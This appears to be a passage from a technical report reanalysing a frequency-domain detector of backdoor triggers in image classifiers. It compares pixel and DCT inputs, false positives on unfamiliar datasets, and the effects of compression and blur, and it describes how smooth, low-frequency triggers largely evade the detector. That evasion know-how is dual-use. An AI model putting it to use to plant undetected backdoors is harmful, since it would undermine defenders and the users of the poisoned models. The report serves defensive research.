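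In a DCT table, strong and weak coefficients lie in different places. A small filter near the high-frequency corner covers only weak coefficients, so no strong ones can mask them. The six-layer network that Zeng and colleagues used reduces its 32×32 input to a 4×4 grid with 128 numbers in each cell, then gives each number its own weight. It can therefore learn to treat strong values as suspicious in the high-frequency corner but normal in the opposite one. Moving a patch across the image changes the signs and some of the sizes of the high-frequency coefficients but still leaves energy in that corner.

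This plausibly explains why frequencies suit such a network, but pixel networks can use fine detail too. Frank and colleagues trained a small network with four convolutional layers to trace bedroom pictures to their source, and it was right 99.0% of the time on pixels and 99.6% on coefficients. With only a fifth of the training data, accuracy fell to 85.8% on pixels but only to 99.1% on coefficients. Training a much larger network until its performance settled took about 4,000 steps with pixels and about 300 with coefficients. The pixel networks could learn the traces that GANs leave, but they needed more examples and more training steps. It is uncertain how much of that difference comes from the DCT, because these coefficients, too, had been log-transformed and standardised.

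### Which explanation fits the 2021 experiment?

Zeng and colleagues do not say whether they took logarithms of the coefficients or rescaled them before training. They mention clipping values and using an exponential calculation for the face heatmaps, but only to make the pictures clearer. The description of their code in *frequency-backdoor* (YiZeng623, 2021) doesn't include this information either, so only the detector program itself could show whether they took either step.

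For faces, both detectors were linear, so it matters a great deal whether Zeng and colleagues took logarithms of the frequency coefficients. If they didn't, some linear pixel detector would give exactly the same results as the frequency detector, because a linear function of the coefficients, rescaled or not, is also a linear function of the pixels. In that case, the pixel detector in the experiment did far worse because training failed to find the right weights. If they did take logarithms, the frequency detector had a non-linear step that the pixel detector lacked, and the comparison measured the combined effect of that step and the change of coordinates.

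Neither version explains everything. With unlogged coefficients, it is hard to see what a linear detector could have learned from the imitation triggers. White rectangles at random places average out to a smooth brightening of the picture, and Gaussian noise averages out to almost nothing, so the detector would have little reason to give much weight to sharp edges. Logarithms remove this difficulty, but the paper doesn't mention them.

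The face detectors also had more than ten times as many weights as training images. A linear model with that many inputs can almost certainly fit its training labels perfectly, from pixels or from coefficients, with many different sets of weights. Which set it reaches depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the scale of the inputs, so Adam's bias towards certain coordinates could matter a great deal. Combined with the high learning rate, that bias is a plausible explanation for the pixel detector's failure. Training a version with plain gradient descent would test this, but Zeng and colleagues did not do so.

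The equivalence proves less for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, where the detectors were convolutional. A six-layer convolutional network on pixels may not be able to compute the same function as a six-layer one on DCT coefficients. A larger network could, by computing the DCT in an extra first layer, so the pixels still contained the information. The size of the inputs, the layout of the DCT table and the Adam optimizer could each have contributed to the gap, and the published results do not separate their effects.

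A fairly small experiment could test why the frequency detector catches more poisoned images than the pixel detector. It would divide each DCT coefficient by its standard deviation among clean images, transform the result back into pixels, and train the same pixel detector on these whitened images. If the detection rate rose to the frequency detector's level, the main cause of the gap would be the imbalance between low and high frequencies, not the use of pixels. If the gap remained, a second run on unscaled coefficients, with and without the logarithm, would show how much of it the logarithm explains.

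## Does the gap close when the pixel detector is stronger?

Later studies reran the 2021 frequency detector but not its pixel counterpart, so the best evidence on stronger pixel detectors comes from a related task, telling computer-generated images from photographs. Researchers have tried both pixels and frequencies on this task with many kinds of classifier. A convolutional network does almost as well with pixels as with frequencies if it has plenty of training data and the test images come from a generator it trained on. With less data or an unfamiliar generator, it can do much worse with pixels than with frequencies.

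This evidence carries over to triggers only in part. A generator leaves traces across the whole image, while a trigger may change nine pixels.

### The experiment behind the backdoor study

Zeng and colleagues name the success of frequency-based detectors for GAN images as their inspiration and cite Frank and colleagues, whose ridge regression recognised generated faces far more reliably from DCT coefficients than from pixels. Frank and colleagues also compared the two inputs on the five-way task of naming an image's source, using classifiers of very different strength. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

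| Classifier | Faces, pixels | Faces, DCT | Bedrooms, pixels | Bedrooms, DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 29.2 | 71.6 | 40.0 | 81.6 |
| Eigenfaces | 57.6 | 88.4 | 47.1 | 94.3 |
| Small network | 97.8 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Large network | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Small network, a fifth of the data | 96.3 | 98.5 | 85.8 | 99.1 |
| Large network, a fifth of the data | 98.6 | 99.6 | 92.3 | 99.4 |

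The Eigenfaces method compresses each image to its principal components and classifies them with a linear support vector machine. The small network has about 170,000 weights and the large one about 9 million. The results in the DCT columns benefit from taking logarithms and standardising, which were not applied to the pixels.

On faces, the gap shrinks from 42 points for nearest neighbours to 31 for Eigenfaces, 1.3 for the small network and 0.2 for the large one. The two simple methods trained on only 100,000 images and the networks on 500,000, but the networks stay far ahead on pixels even when they also train on 100,000.

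The remaining gap could matter to a defender. The small network misclassified 2.2% of faces from pixels and 0.9% from coefficients, a difference of more than 600 images in a training set of 50,000.

Cutting the data to a fifth widens the gap, most of all for the small network on bedrooms, where accuracy is 13 points lower on pixels than on coefficients. The large network loses about half as much accuracy on the same pixels, so its extra capacity makes up for some of the missing data. Extra capacity also helps on coefficients. When Frank and colleagues changed how StyleGAN enlarges images, ridge regression on coefficients scored between 84% and 98% across the three versions, while the small network scored 100% on all of them.

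These results fit the face half of the 2021 backdoor experiment, where both detectors were linear and had only about 22,000 training images. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain. The pixel detector there caught only 26% of poisoned images, even though it had more weights than Frank and colleagues' small network and as many training images (100,000) as their reduced-data runs. One important difference is that Frank and colleagues tested on new images from the same GANs they had trained on, while the backdoor detector was trained on imitation triggers and tested on real ones.

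### Subtracting what the neighbours predict

A technique from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, can help a detector that still works from pixels. Hiding a message often changes a pixel's brightness by only one step. Steganalysts predict each pixel from its neighbours and keep only the error, called the residual, which *Steganalysis of Image with Adaptively Parametric Activation* (2022) defines as the predicted value minus the real one.

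A very simple filter of this kind predicts each pixel as the average of the pixels to its left and right. Suppose a row brightens by 2 from each pixel to the next, and an attacker covers three of the pixels with a patch of brightness 200. Around the patch, the filter gives:

| | Slope | Slope | Patch | Patch | Patch | Slope | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 102 | 104 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 112 | 114 |
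| Prediction | 102 | 151 | 152 | 200 | 156 | 157 | 114 |
| Residual | 0 | 47 | −48 | 0 | −44 | 45 | 0 |

The average of two neighbours exactly predicts the slope and the inside of the patch, so both disappear and only the patch's edges are left. Few clean pictures contain jumps between neighbours as large as those at the edges, though many contain pixels of brightness 200.

This is a high-pass filter. In a row of 32 pixels, it shrinks the slowest-varying DCT pattern to about 1/200 of its strength and doubles the fastest-varying one. A network could learn such a filter from raw pixels, but building it in makes that unnecessary.

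Steganalysis filters usually take in more neighbours. The review *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) prints one that covers 5×5 pixels. The weight of each pixel depends on its place in this window:

| Place in the window | Number of pixels | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | −1 |
| Directly above, below, left or right of the centre | 4 | 2/3 |
| Diagonally next to the centre | 4 | −1/2 |
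| Middle of an outer side | 4 | −1/6 |
| Corner | 4 | −1/12 |
| Rest of the outer ring | 8 | 1/6 |

The weights in every row and every column of the window add up to zero, so the filter gives 0 on flat areas, on even slopes, and along any straight horizontal or vertical edge that crosses the whole 5×5 window. A large rectangular patch therefore shows up mainly at its corners, where the four nearest pixels each get a residual of a quarter of the brightness step. A single altered pixel is much easier to detect because its residual is as large as the change. A detector that used only this filter would miss most of a large patch's outline, so it makes sense to combine several filters. The steganalysis network in *Yedrouj-Net* (2018) uses 30.

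According to *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for Image Steganalysis with Shared Normalization* (2017), such filters remove most of the picture's content, which makes the hidden signal stronger by comparison. The 2019 review adds that networks train faster with the filters and probably need them when the training set is small, such as 4,000 pairs of images with and without a message. Later designers did without the filters, and *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis* (2021) names SRNet as the first network to learn the whole task from unfiltered images. As with Frank and colleagues' networks, the choice of input seems to matter most when data are scarce.

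A residual does not guarantee a good detector, though. Frank and colleagues also tested an older method that extracts high-frequency residuals and looks for a pattern common to each generator. It identified the source of 64.3% of bedroom images and 80.1% of face images, well below either network's accuracy on plain pixels.

### Generators that the detector has not seen

In *Beyond the Spectrum*, He, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared raw pixels, DCT coefficients and a more elaborate residual. To compute the residual, they trained a network to restore real images that had lost resolution. They then shrank each test image, restored it with the network, and took the difference between the result and the original. The network tends to make larger errors on generated images because it was trained only on real ones.

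They trained detectors on faces from one GAN and tested them on faces from the same GAN or a different one. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Input | Same GAN in training and test | Trained on ProGAN, tested on StyleGAN | Trained on StyleGAN, tested on ProGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 99.9 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| DCT coefficients | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Pixel residual | 100 | 99.8 | 98.2 |

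Detectors using pixels and frequency coefficients perform about equally well when the training and test images come from the same GAN, but the raw-pixel detector's accuracy drops almost to chance when the GANs differ. The test sets were half real and half generated, and the detector had made almost no mistakes on real faces in the same-GAN test. If the real faces were the same each time, an accuracy of 51.6% means it caught only about 3% of StyleGAN's images. By the same reasoning, it caught about 6% of the other GAN's images when trained on StyleGAN.

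The pixel detector in the backdoor experiment failed in the same way on CIFAR-10, rarely flagging a clean image but missing nearly every white square. A network trained on raw pixels can probably learn just the first trace that separates its training images, even if that trace appears only in them. Another result supports this. When He and colleagues tested on images from a version of ProGAN adjusted to produce a more natural spectrum, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 58.0% on raw pixels but stayed at 99.9% on coefficients.

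An unseen trigger resembles an unseen generator more than a seen one, so this is the closest parallel to the backdoor test. It suggests that a stronger network alone would not make a pixel detector work, but removing the picture's content might. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the classifiers probably differed as well as the inputs. He and colleagues took the raw-pixel and DCT detectors from earlier work but trained their own network on the residuals.

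Frequency-based detection did not always generalize either, as the DCT detector largely failed on images from a third GAN, StarGAN2. When He and colleagues switched to a different collection of faces, with images from StyleGAN and its successor, average accuracy was 47.9% for raw pixels, 82.2% for coefficients and 82.5% for the residual.

### Pixels ahead of frequencies in 2026

Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) report the clearest result in favour of pixels in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*. They trained a small convolutional network to identify which of 25 image generators had made a picture, so guessing would score 4%. With 75 training images per generator, the network was right 91.3% of the time on raw pixels. The better of two types of classifier scored 70.9% on the logarithms of DCT magnitudes.

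Frank and colleagues had found the opposite when data were scarce. The network may explain part of the difference. It averages its last layer over all positions, which suits a trace that looks the same everywhere in a picture. In a DCT table, however, each position represents a different frequency, and averaging discards most of that information. The other classifier tested, a fully connected network, keeps positions distinct but has to learn about each one separately. Taking magnitudes also discards the signs of the coefficients. This experiment tested frequencies with a network designed for pixels, whereas the backdoor experiment had apparently tested pixels with one chosen for frequencies. In both, the network's intended input did better.

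The pixel network still relied mostly on high frequencies. Livne and colleagues took a version trained on ten times as much data and filtered its test images. Its accuracy fell from 98.9% to 46.1% when they removed the lower half of the frequency range, and to 13.8% when they removed the upper half. They also added the fine detail from one generator's image to a real photograph or a plain grey field. The stronger they made this detail, the more often the network attributed the result to that generator. Given suitable training, a convolutional network can evidently learn to find high-frequency traces in raw pixels.

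A pixel detector can also find very faint changes. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) altered handwritten digits so slightly that the copies looked almost identical to the originals. The changes were a faint blur, faint noise, a reduction from 256 brightness levels to 64, and alterations to just a few pixels. For each kind of change, a network trained to detect it did so with over 90% accuracy from pixels alone. The backdoor study's pixel detector, by contrast, caught none of the CIFAR-10 images with a few altered pixels. But Rafi and colleagues' network had trained on the same change it had to find, and altered pixels are much easier to detect against a digit's plain black background than in a photograph.

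Residuals helped when the detector had no labels to learn from. In *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) passed images through a pretrained network without retraining it, then used k-means to split the resulting features into two groups, with ten real images as a guide. Average accuracy on four collections was 76.0% with raw colour images and 85.8% with residuals produced by another pretrained network. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports two accuracies for the full method on one collection, 97.5% and 91.6%. An improvement makes sense because clustering follows whatever varies most, and a residual removes much of the picture's content.

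A detector can use both pixels and frequencies. The review *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that combining them can improve results on new generators. *SPARK-IL* (2026) found a gain of 3.7% from adding a Fourier transform of the pixels to a baseline detector. Large pretrained models may also find evidence outside the high frequencies. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector of this kind whose performance barely drops under moderate compression, which mainly disturbs fine detail. Such a detector could help against a generated facial feature, but it would probably do little against a few altered pixels.

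### A fair test for triggers

A fair backdoor test would compute every input from a single set of image files and put clean and poisoned images through the same resizing, rounding and compression. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that compression and resizing leave high-frequency traces, which a classifier can mistake for a feature of one group. An easy check is to run the poisoning program with an empty trigger and train each detector to tell its output from untouched images. No classifier should beat 50% on two samples from the same source, a principle from Rafi and colleagues, so a detector that does better on this check is detecting a difference in processing.

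The researchers would then search for a good network separately for each input. The eight designs that Zeng and colleagues tried on frequencies could serve as a common starting list, with a residual filter as an extra option for pixels. Livne and colleagues' result suggests that using the same network for both inputs would bias the comparison. One network's failure also does not prove that there is nothing to find, which is why Rafi and colleagues train several and take the best. The researchers would choose networks on some triggers and report results on others, so that the selection does not inflate the results. Eight designs, three learning rates and five random starts make 120 runs per input, which is feasible when the largest design has fewer than 400,000 weights.

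A fair comparison should standardise each pixel position and each DCT coefficient individually, and test the logarithms of the coefficients as a separate condition. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from scaling or taking logarithms could be attributed to the DCT.

Both detectors would train on the same clean images and the same imitation triggers. Repeating the test with a fifth of the data would show whether the pixel detector only needs more examples. Another run should leave out the imitations that resemble the trigger under test, for example by training without rectangles and testing on the white square. This comes closest to the test on an unseen generator, where raw pixels did badly.

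Finally, the researchers should compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate. They could set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean images kept out of training, then measure detection on the test set. They could check the 1% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 clean test images, or about half a point with the 1,384 clean faces of the 2021 test.

The researchers should report each detector's detection rate on both fresh imitation triggers and real ones. If a pixel detector did well on the imitations but badly on the real triggers, a larger network trained on the same imitations might well fail on the real triggers too.

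## When do frequency detectors also discard clean images?

The frequency detectors' low false-positive rates in 2021 came from tests on the same datasets they were trained on. When Zeng and colleagues tested three of their frequency detectors on other datasets, the detectors still caught most triggers but also flagged between 61% and 76% of the clean images.

### Three detectors on unfamiliar traffic signs

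Zeng and colleagues took three detectors, one trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, one on the German traffic signs of GTSRB, and one on both, and ran them on GTSRB or on the Chinese traffic signs of TSRD. They then fine-tuned each detector by briefly continuing its training on 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 randomly altered copies. None of these images appeared in the test.

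The false-positive rates below are this report's arithmetic, again using F = 100 + D − 2A. All figures are percentages.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fine-tuned | Mean detection | Lowest detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | No | 99.2 | 96.2 (blend) | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Yes | 91.2 | 45.7 (blend) | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | No | 95.7 | 86.4 (blend) | 75.7 |
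| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | Yes | 92.9 | 84.0 (natural object) | 24.8 |
| GTSRB | TSRD | No | 93.4 | 86.8 (white square) | 70.9 |
| GTSRB | TSRD | Yes | 97.1 | 87.1 (white square) | 33.1 |
| Both | TSRD | No | 94.0 | 89.7 (blend) | 61.3 |
| Both | TSRD | Yes | 96.8 | 89.8 (white square) | 29.2 |

In seven of the eight rows, the formula gives nearly the same rate for every trigger, as it should. The exception is the fine-tuned detector on GTSRB, where five triggers give 17.1%, the blend gives 16.7% and the natural object gives 9.0%. The printed accuracy for the natural object, 94.03%, should probably be close to 90%.

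Without fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector flagged 96% to 100% of the poisoned German signs, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the clean ones. On Chinese signs, it beat random flagging by only 20 percentage points. The pixel detector failed on faces in much the same way.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on a larger dataset transfer better, and the combined detector had the lowest false-positive rate on TSRD before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning it no longer had an advantage. Its average accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 84.1% for the detector first trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

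### What 100 clean images can fix

Fine-tuning on 100 images cut the CIFAR-10 detector's false-positive rate on German signs from 63% to 17%. A detector trained on all 35,288 clean German training signs had a rate of 12%, so fine-tuning closed about nine tenths of the gap. On Chinese signs, the rates were still 25% to 33% after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on German signs (GTSRB) also lowered the detection rate for the blended trigger from 96% to 46%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the large difference between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and note that blend detection recovered on the Chinese signs in TSRD, which they consider more similar to CIFAR-10. The false positives don't fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector flagged more clean images on TSRD than on GTSRB, so the Chinese signs seem to have been less like its training data, yet fine-tuning on them raised blend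 detection from 86% to 92%.

A simpler explanation is that the detector would have flagged many of the blended signs even without the blend. Before fine-tuning, it flagged 63% of German signs with no trigger, so the blend added only 33 percentage points. Once the detector accepted ordinary signs, a faint blend may no longer have been enough for it to flag an image. With only 200 training images, chance may also have played a part.

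Fine-tuning also requires 100 images that the defender knows are clean. If some of them carry the trigger, the detector learns to treat the trigger as normal.

### Why an ordinary photograph can look poisoned

The detector learns how much fine detail is normal in one collection of images. A sharper camera, a noisier sensor or printed lettering can add detail that the training collection lacked. This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured, because Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the difference between datasets without testing which difference mattered.

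The detector had learned to flag noise, shadows and rectangles added to CIFAR-10 photographs as imitation triggers. This probably made it discard more clean photographs of roads, which can contain the same features. A picture taken at dusk is noisy, a branch can cast a shadow across a sign, and many signs are white panels with hard edges.

Extra detail does not make every detector less accurate. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on a large collection of real and generated pictures, sorted by the share of their energy at high frequencies. Error rates, averaged over 16 detectors, stayed flat from the smoothest pictures to the most detailed. However, most of those detectors do not work on frequencies, and one detector could do badly on detailed pictures without changing the average much.

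### Shrinking, enlarging and cropping

The detectors for small images accept only 32×32 pixels, so most photographs have to be cropped or rescaled first. A row of 32 pixels with a soft edge in the middle illustrates how this changes the coefficients. The row has fourteen zeros, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then fourteen ones. A detector that accepts eight pixels can receive either the middle eight or the whole row shrunk fourfold by averaging. The last two rows of the table use a four-pixel image, 0, 0, 1, 1, enlarged to eight pixels.

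| Preparation | Resulting row | Share of variation in coefficients 4 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Crop the middle | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.5% |
| Shrink fourfold | 0, 0, 0, 0.15, 0.85, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4% |
| Enlarge by linear interpolation | 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5% |
| Enlarge by copying pixels | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7.8% |

Shrinking an image squeezes soft edges into fewer pixels, so the share of fine detail is about five times as high as after cropping. Enlarging an image by interpolation lowers that share because it adds no new detail, while enlarging it by copying pixels leaves abrupt steps between the copied blocks.

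The GTSRB detector flagged 12% of clean signs even on its own dataset, possibly because the original images vary widely in size. Small signs become soft when enlarged, while large ones become sharp when shrunk. The sharpest clean signs could easily overlap in frequency content with soft signs that carry a trigger.

Whether images are resized or cropped can affect how many real photographs a detector of AI-generated images wrongly flags. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, tested several detectors on both resized and cropped images. FreqNet, which works in the frequency domain, flagged 34.1% of real photographs after resizing and 15.4% after cropping, while its detection rate was 66.4% after resizing and 63.5% after cropping. Resizing also produced more false positives than cropping for NPR, which compares neighbouring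 pixels. Its false positive rate was 6.2% after resizing and 0.7% after cropping, and its detection rate was 41.9% after resizing and 36.9% after cropping.

### JPEG compression, step by step

JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and takes the DCT of each block. It divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The divisors are larger for high frequencies, where people notice errors less. When the file is opened, the decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same divisors and reverses the DCT.

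Suppose that every row of a block has four pixels of brightness 100 followed by four of 140. The standard brightness table for quality 50 then has this effect on the horizontal coefficients:

| Coefficient | Before | Divisor | Rounded | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −145.0 | 11 | −13 | −143 |
| 3 | 50.9 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 5 | −34.0 | 40 | −1 | −40 |
| 7 | 28.8 | 61 | 0 | 0 |

The highest frequency disappears, and coefficient 5 becomes stronger. Each row is now roughly 98, 104, 96, 104, 136, 144, 136, 142, so the two flat areas have gained a ripple.

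If a sky brightens gently, by one level every four pixels, all its coefficients except each block's average round to zero. Each block becomes flat, and the brightness jumps by two levels at every block border. In an image 32 pixels wide, these regularly spaced jumps put energy around coefficients 8, 16 and 24.

Compression can remove a trigger's faint traces and add traces of its own. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that high-frequency energy in images rebuilt by an autoencoder fell as JPEG quality dropped from 90 to 60, although an excess at the highest frequencies remained visible. *FAIR* (2026) attributes one detector's poor results at quality 50 to the false edges that compression adds between blocks.

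A detector can learn to recognise compression instead of what it is supposed to find. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined a collection in which all the real faces shared one JPEG table and all the generated faces shared another, so the file header was enough to separate them. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* describes a trained detector that relied entirely on JPEG traces. Zeng and colleagues largely avoided this problem in training because they made the altered images from the clean ones. But if the clean images contained few JPEG traces, nothing in training would have taught the detector that such traces are harmless.

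Zhu and colleagues measured a much higher false-positive rate for the frequency detector on CIFAR-10 than the rate in the original test. They used the pretrained detector that Zeng and colleagues supplied, so a difference in training is an unlikely cause. The cause may again be a difference in how the images were prepared, such as a different brightness scale.

### Blur and noise

A light blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. In a row of 32 pixels, this halves DCT coefficient 16 and reduces coefficient 31 to about 0.2% of its original value. A detector that flags excess fine detail should therefore miss more triggers in blurred images and raise fewer false alarms.

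Random noise adds the same variance to every coefficient, so it has the largest relative effect at high frequencies, where photographs have the least variance. In the random-step model, with neighbouring pixels typically differing by 5% of the brightness range, noise with a variance of 20 (about 4.5 grey levels) increases the variance of coefficient 31 by half, but that of coefficient 1 by only about a thousandth. The spectrum of a clean but grainy image therefore resembles that of an image with a trigger.

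Frank and colleagues tested their small network for bedroom pictures against blur, cropping, compression and noise, altering about half of the images in each test. They also trained a second version on data altered in the same way. The task was again to name each picture's source, so the results are five-way accuracies and do not give a false-positive rate.

| Alteration | Trained on unaltered images | Trained on similarly altered images | First network, altered images only (estimate) |
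|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.4% | 93.6% | 23% |
| Crop of 5–20%, enlarged again | 83.5% | 98.8% | 67% |
| JPEG, quality 10–75 | 71.9% | 94.8% | 44% |
| Noise, variance 5–20 | 49.0% | 89.6% | About 0% |
| All four kinds in one test | 67.8% | 92.2% | – |

The last column is this report's estimate, which assumes that the network still classified the unaltered half with its usual accuracy of 99.6%. Guessing would give 20%, so the network was about as accurate as guessing on blurred images and less accurate than guessing on noisy ones.

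Frank and colleagues report that networks using DCT coefficients withstood every perturbation tested except noise better than networks using pixels. The difference was sometimes small. After training on cropped images, accuracy was 98.8% with coefficients and 97.8% with pixels. The exception for noise makes sense because they had standardised the coefficients, which amplifies the weak high frequencies.

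Later results on compressed images are less favourable to frequency detectors. *Look Closer* (2026) compares the DCT method of Frank and colleagues with CNNSpot, a pixel network, on compressed images from eight sources. CNNSpot was more accurate on five of them and averaged 77.5%, against 70.4% for the DCT method. Its original training procedure includes blurred and compressed images, which may explain its higher accuracy better than its use of pixels does.

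Training on altered images can reduce false alarms as well as misses. Pandey (2026) found this with blur in *Déjà VAE*. One detector, AEROBLADE, passes each picture through an image generator's autoencoder and flags the picture if it hardly changes. Real photographs with little fine detail hardly change either. With its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary photographs, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of mildly blurred ones. One of Pandey's detectors flagged 39.9% of blurred photographs at the same setting, and 4.0% once its training included blurred photographs labelled as real. That training also lowered its detection rate by 8.6 percentage points.

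Blur causes false alarms here because these detectors treat smoothness as a sign that an image was generated. The backdoor detector treats sharpness as a sign of a trigger, so the same alteration can have the opposite effect on it.

Compression can disable some of the triggers it hides from a detector. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports that one backdoor detector caught slightly fewer triggers at JPEG quality 20, but the attack did not succeed more often, because some damaged triggers no longer activated the backdoor.

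### Do pixel detectors raise fewer false alarms on new images?

Zeng and colleagues did not run their pixel detector on an unfamiliar dataset, so the best comparison again comes from generated images. Li and colleagues trained eleven detectors on the same pictures from two generators and tested them on 25 collections, most of them from other generators. These are the average results for five of the detectors, before and after JPEG compression at quality 50:

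| Detector | Input | False positives | Detection | False positives after JPEG | Detection after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | Frequencies | 34.1% | 66.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| DFFreq | Frequencies | 10.4% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 4.3% | 27.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CNNDetection | Pixels | 1.8% | 11.6% | 5.7% | 17.2% |
| CLIPDetection | Features of a pretrained model | 26.7% | 71.5% | 8.9% | 33.0% |

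FreqNet flagged fewer than 1% of real images in the collection for ProGAN, a generator it had trained on, but 75% of those in the collection for Midjourney. The two pixel networks mostly erred by missing generated images. Like FreqNet, CLIPDetection flagged many real images, although its input is not a frequency transform.

Much of the contrast between FreqNet and ResNet-50 comes from their thresholds. The two detectors ranked generated images above real ones about equally well. Average precision, which measures this ranking regardless of the threshold, was 70.1% for FreqNet and 69.3% for ResNet-50. But on unfamiliar images, FreqNet's scores tended to fall on the "generated" side of its threshold and ResNet-50's on the "real" side.

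JPEG compression changed the scores again. FreqNet then flagged almost no images, so both its false positives and its detections nearly disappeared. A lower false-positive rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a detector has improved.

Pixel detectors can also wrongly flag many unfamiliar images. *TrueFake* (2025) tested detectors on pictures before and after people shared them on social networks. MISLNet, a pixel network whose first layer learns to predict each pixel from its neighbours, wrongly flagged about 1% of real faces before sharing and 59% after Facebook had processed them. NPR flagged no faces, real or generated, after Facebook's processing.

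Detectors can have high false-positive rates even on images from a familiar source. Gushchin and colleagues tuned their detectors on real images from the same pool as the test images. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate averaged 16%, but individual detectors' rates ranged from under 1% to 59%. MaskSim, which analyses the frequency spectrum, flagged 41% to 43% of real images, and EFFORT, which adapts a large pretrained model, flagged 52% to 59%.

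Pixel and frequency detectors can therefore both have high false-positive rates. This can happen when new images shift a detector's scores past its threshold, or when the detector separates clean from poisoned images poorly even on images like those it trained on. Poor separation explains why the pixel detector flagged 67% of clean faces, since it had trained on faces from the same dataset. The frequency detector flagged 63% of clean German signs because they shifted its scores; the same design flagged only 12% of them when it had trained on German signs.

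## What happens when the trigger leaves no high-frequency trace?

A smooth trigger is a pattern with almost no high-frequency content. It changes the brightness and colour of a picture gradually, as uneven lighting does, without adding sharp edges or grain. A detector trained to detect excess fine detail therefore has little to detect. In published tests on smooth triggers, the 2021 frequency detector's results have ranged from chance level to an AUC of 0.96.

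### Smooth triggers in the 2021 study

Zeng and colleagues made one smooth trigger for CIFAR-10 and another for GTSRB to find the limits of their detector. They again averaged the DCT tables of 10,000 poisoned images, and this time the heatmaps looked like those of ordinary photographs. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attacks still succeeded 97.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on GTSRB. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on GTSRB.

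They also tried ordinary patches and pictures with the fine detail filtered out as triggers. On CIFAR-10, five of these filtered triggers had an average attack success rate of 75.5%. The models' clean accuracy averaged 76.3%, compared with 85.5% without poisoning, a drop that a buyer might well notice.

On GTSRB, the frequency detector had caught between 93% and 100% of images with sharper triggers. It caught 55% of those with the smooth one. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned the detector on images that carried the smooth trigger:

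| Detector on GTSRB | Detection rate | F1 score | False positives (calculated) | Attack success with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 55.3% | 0.664 | 11% | 41.0% |
| After tuning | 85.5% | 0.863 | 13% | 13.3% |

The false-positive rates are this report's own calculations. If half the test images are poisoned, the false-positive rate is F = 2D/F1 − D − 100, where D is the detection rate, F1 is the F1 score as a fraction, and F and D are in per cent. The detector already flagged about 12% of clean German signs in the earlier tests, so the tuning made it flag few additional clean images.

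Before tuning, the detector missed 44.7% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded on 41.0% of all poisoned images. About 92% of the missed images therefore still activated the backdoor, and the same calculation gives 92% after tuning.

Using the detector to clean the training set as well lowered attack success only slightly further, to 13.0%, probably because many poisoned images remained. If the training set had 35,288 images, as the detector's did, about 3,500 were poisoned, and the detector would have missed 14.5% of them, or about 500. That may be enough for the model to learn the backdoor almost as well as before.

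### Which smooth example to train on

Detection depends heavily on which smooth trigger the defender trains on. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues first tuned the detector on a single filtered trigger. It then recognised that trigger with 95.7% accuracy but failed on other filtered triggers and on the strong smooth trigger.

Zeng and colleagues next tuned the detector on the strong smooth trigger, using 20,000 images, half of them clean. Its accuracy on that trigger was 82.5%, and it caught an average of 89.4% of images with filtered triggers it had not seen. They explain this with distances measured in the detector's last layer, where images with the strong smooth trigger were closer to clean images than those with any other filtered trigger. A boundary that separates these images from clean ones therefore also separates most images with the other filtered triggers.

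This evidence is useful, but it only shows that the detector generalises from a hard trigger to easier ones. The unseen triggers were the cruder filtered kind, which also made weaker attacks. The 82.5% on CIFAR-10 and the 85.5% on GTSRB come from testing the detector on the same trigger it had just been trained on. Zeng and colleagues did not test it on a second strong smooth trigger, which a defender would be most likely to face.

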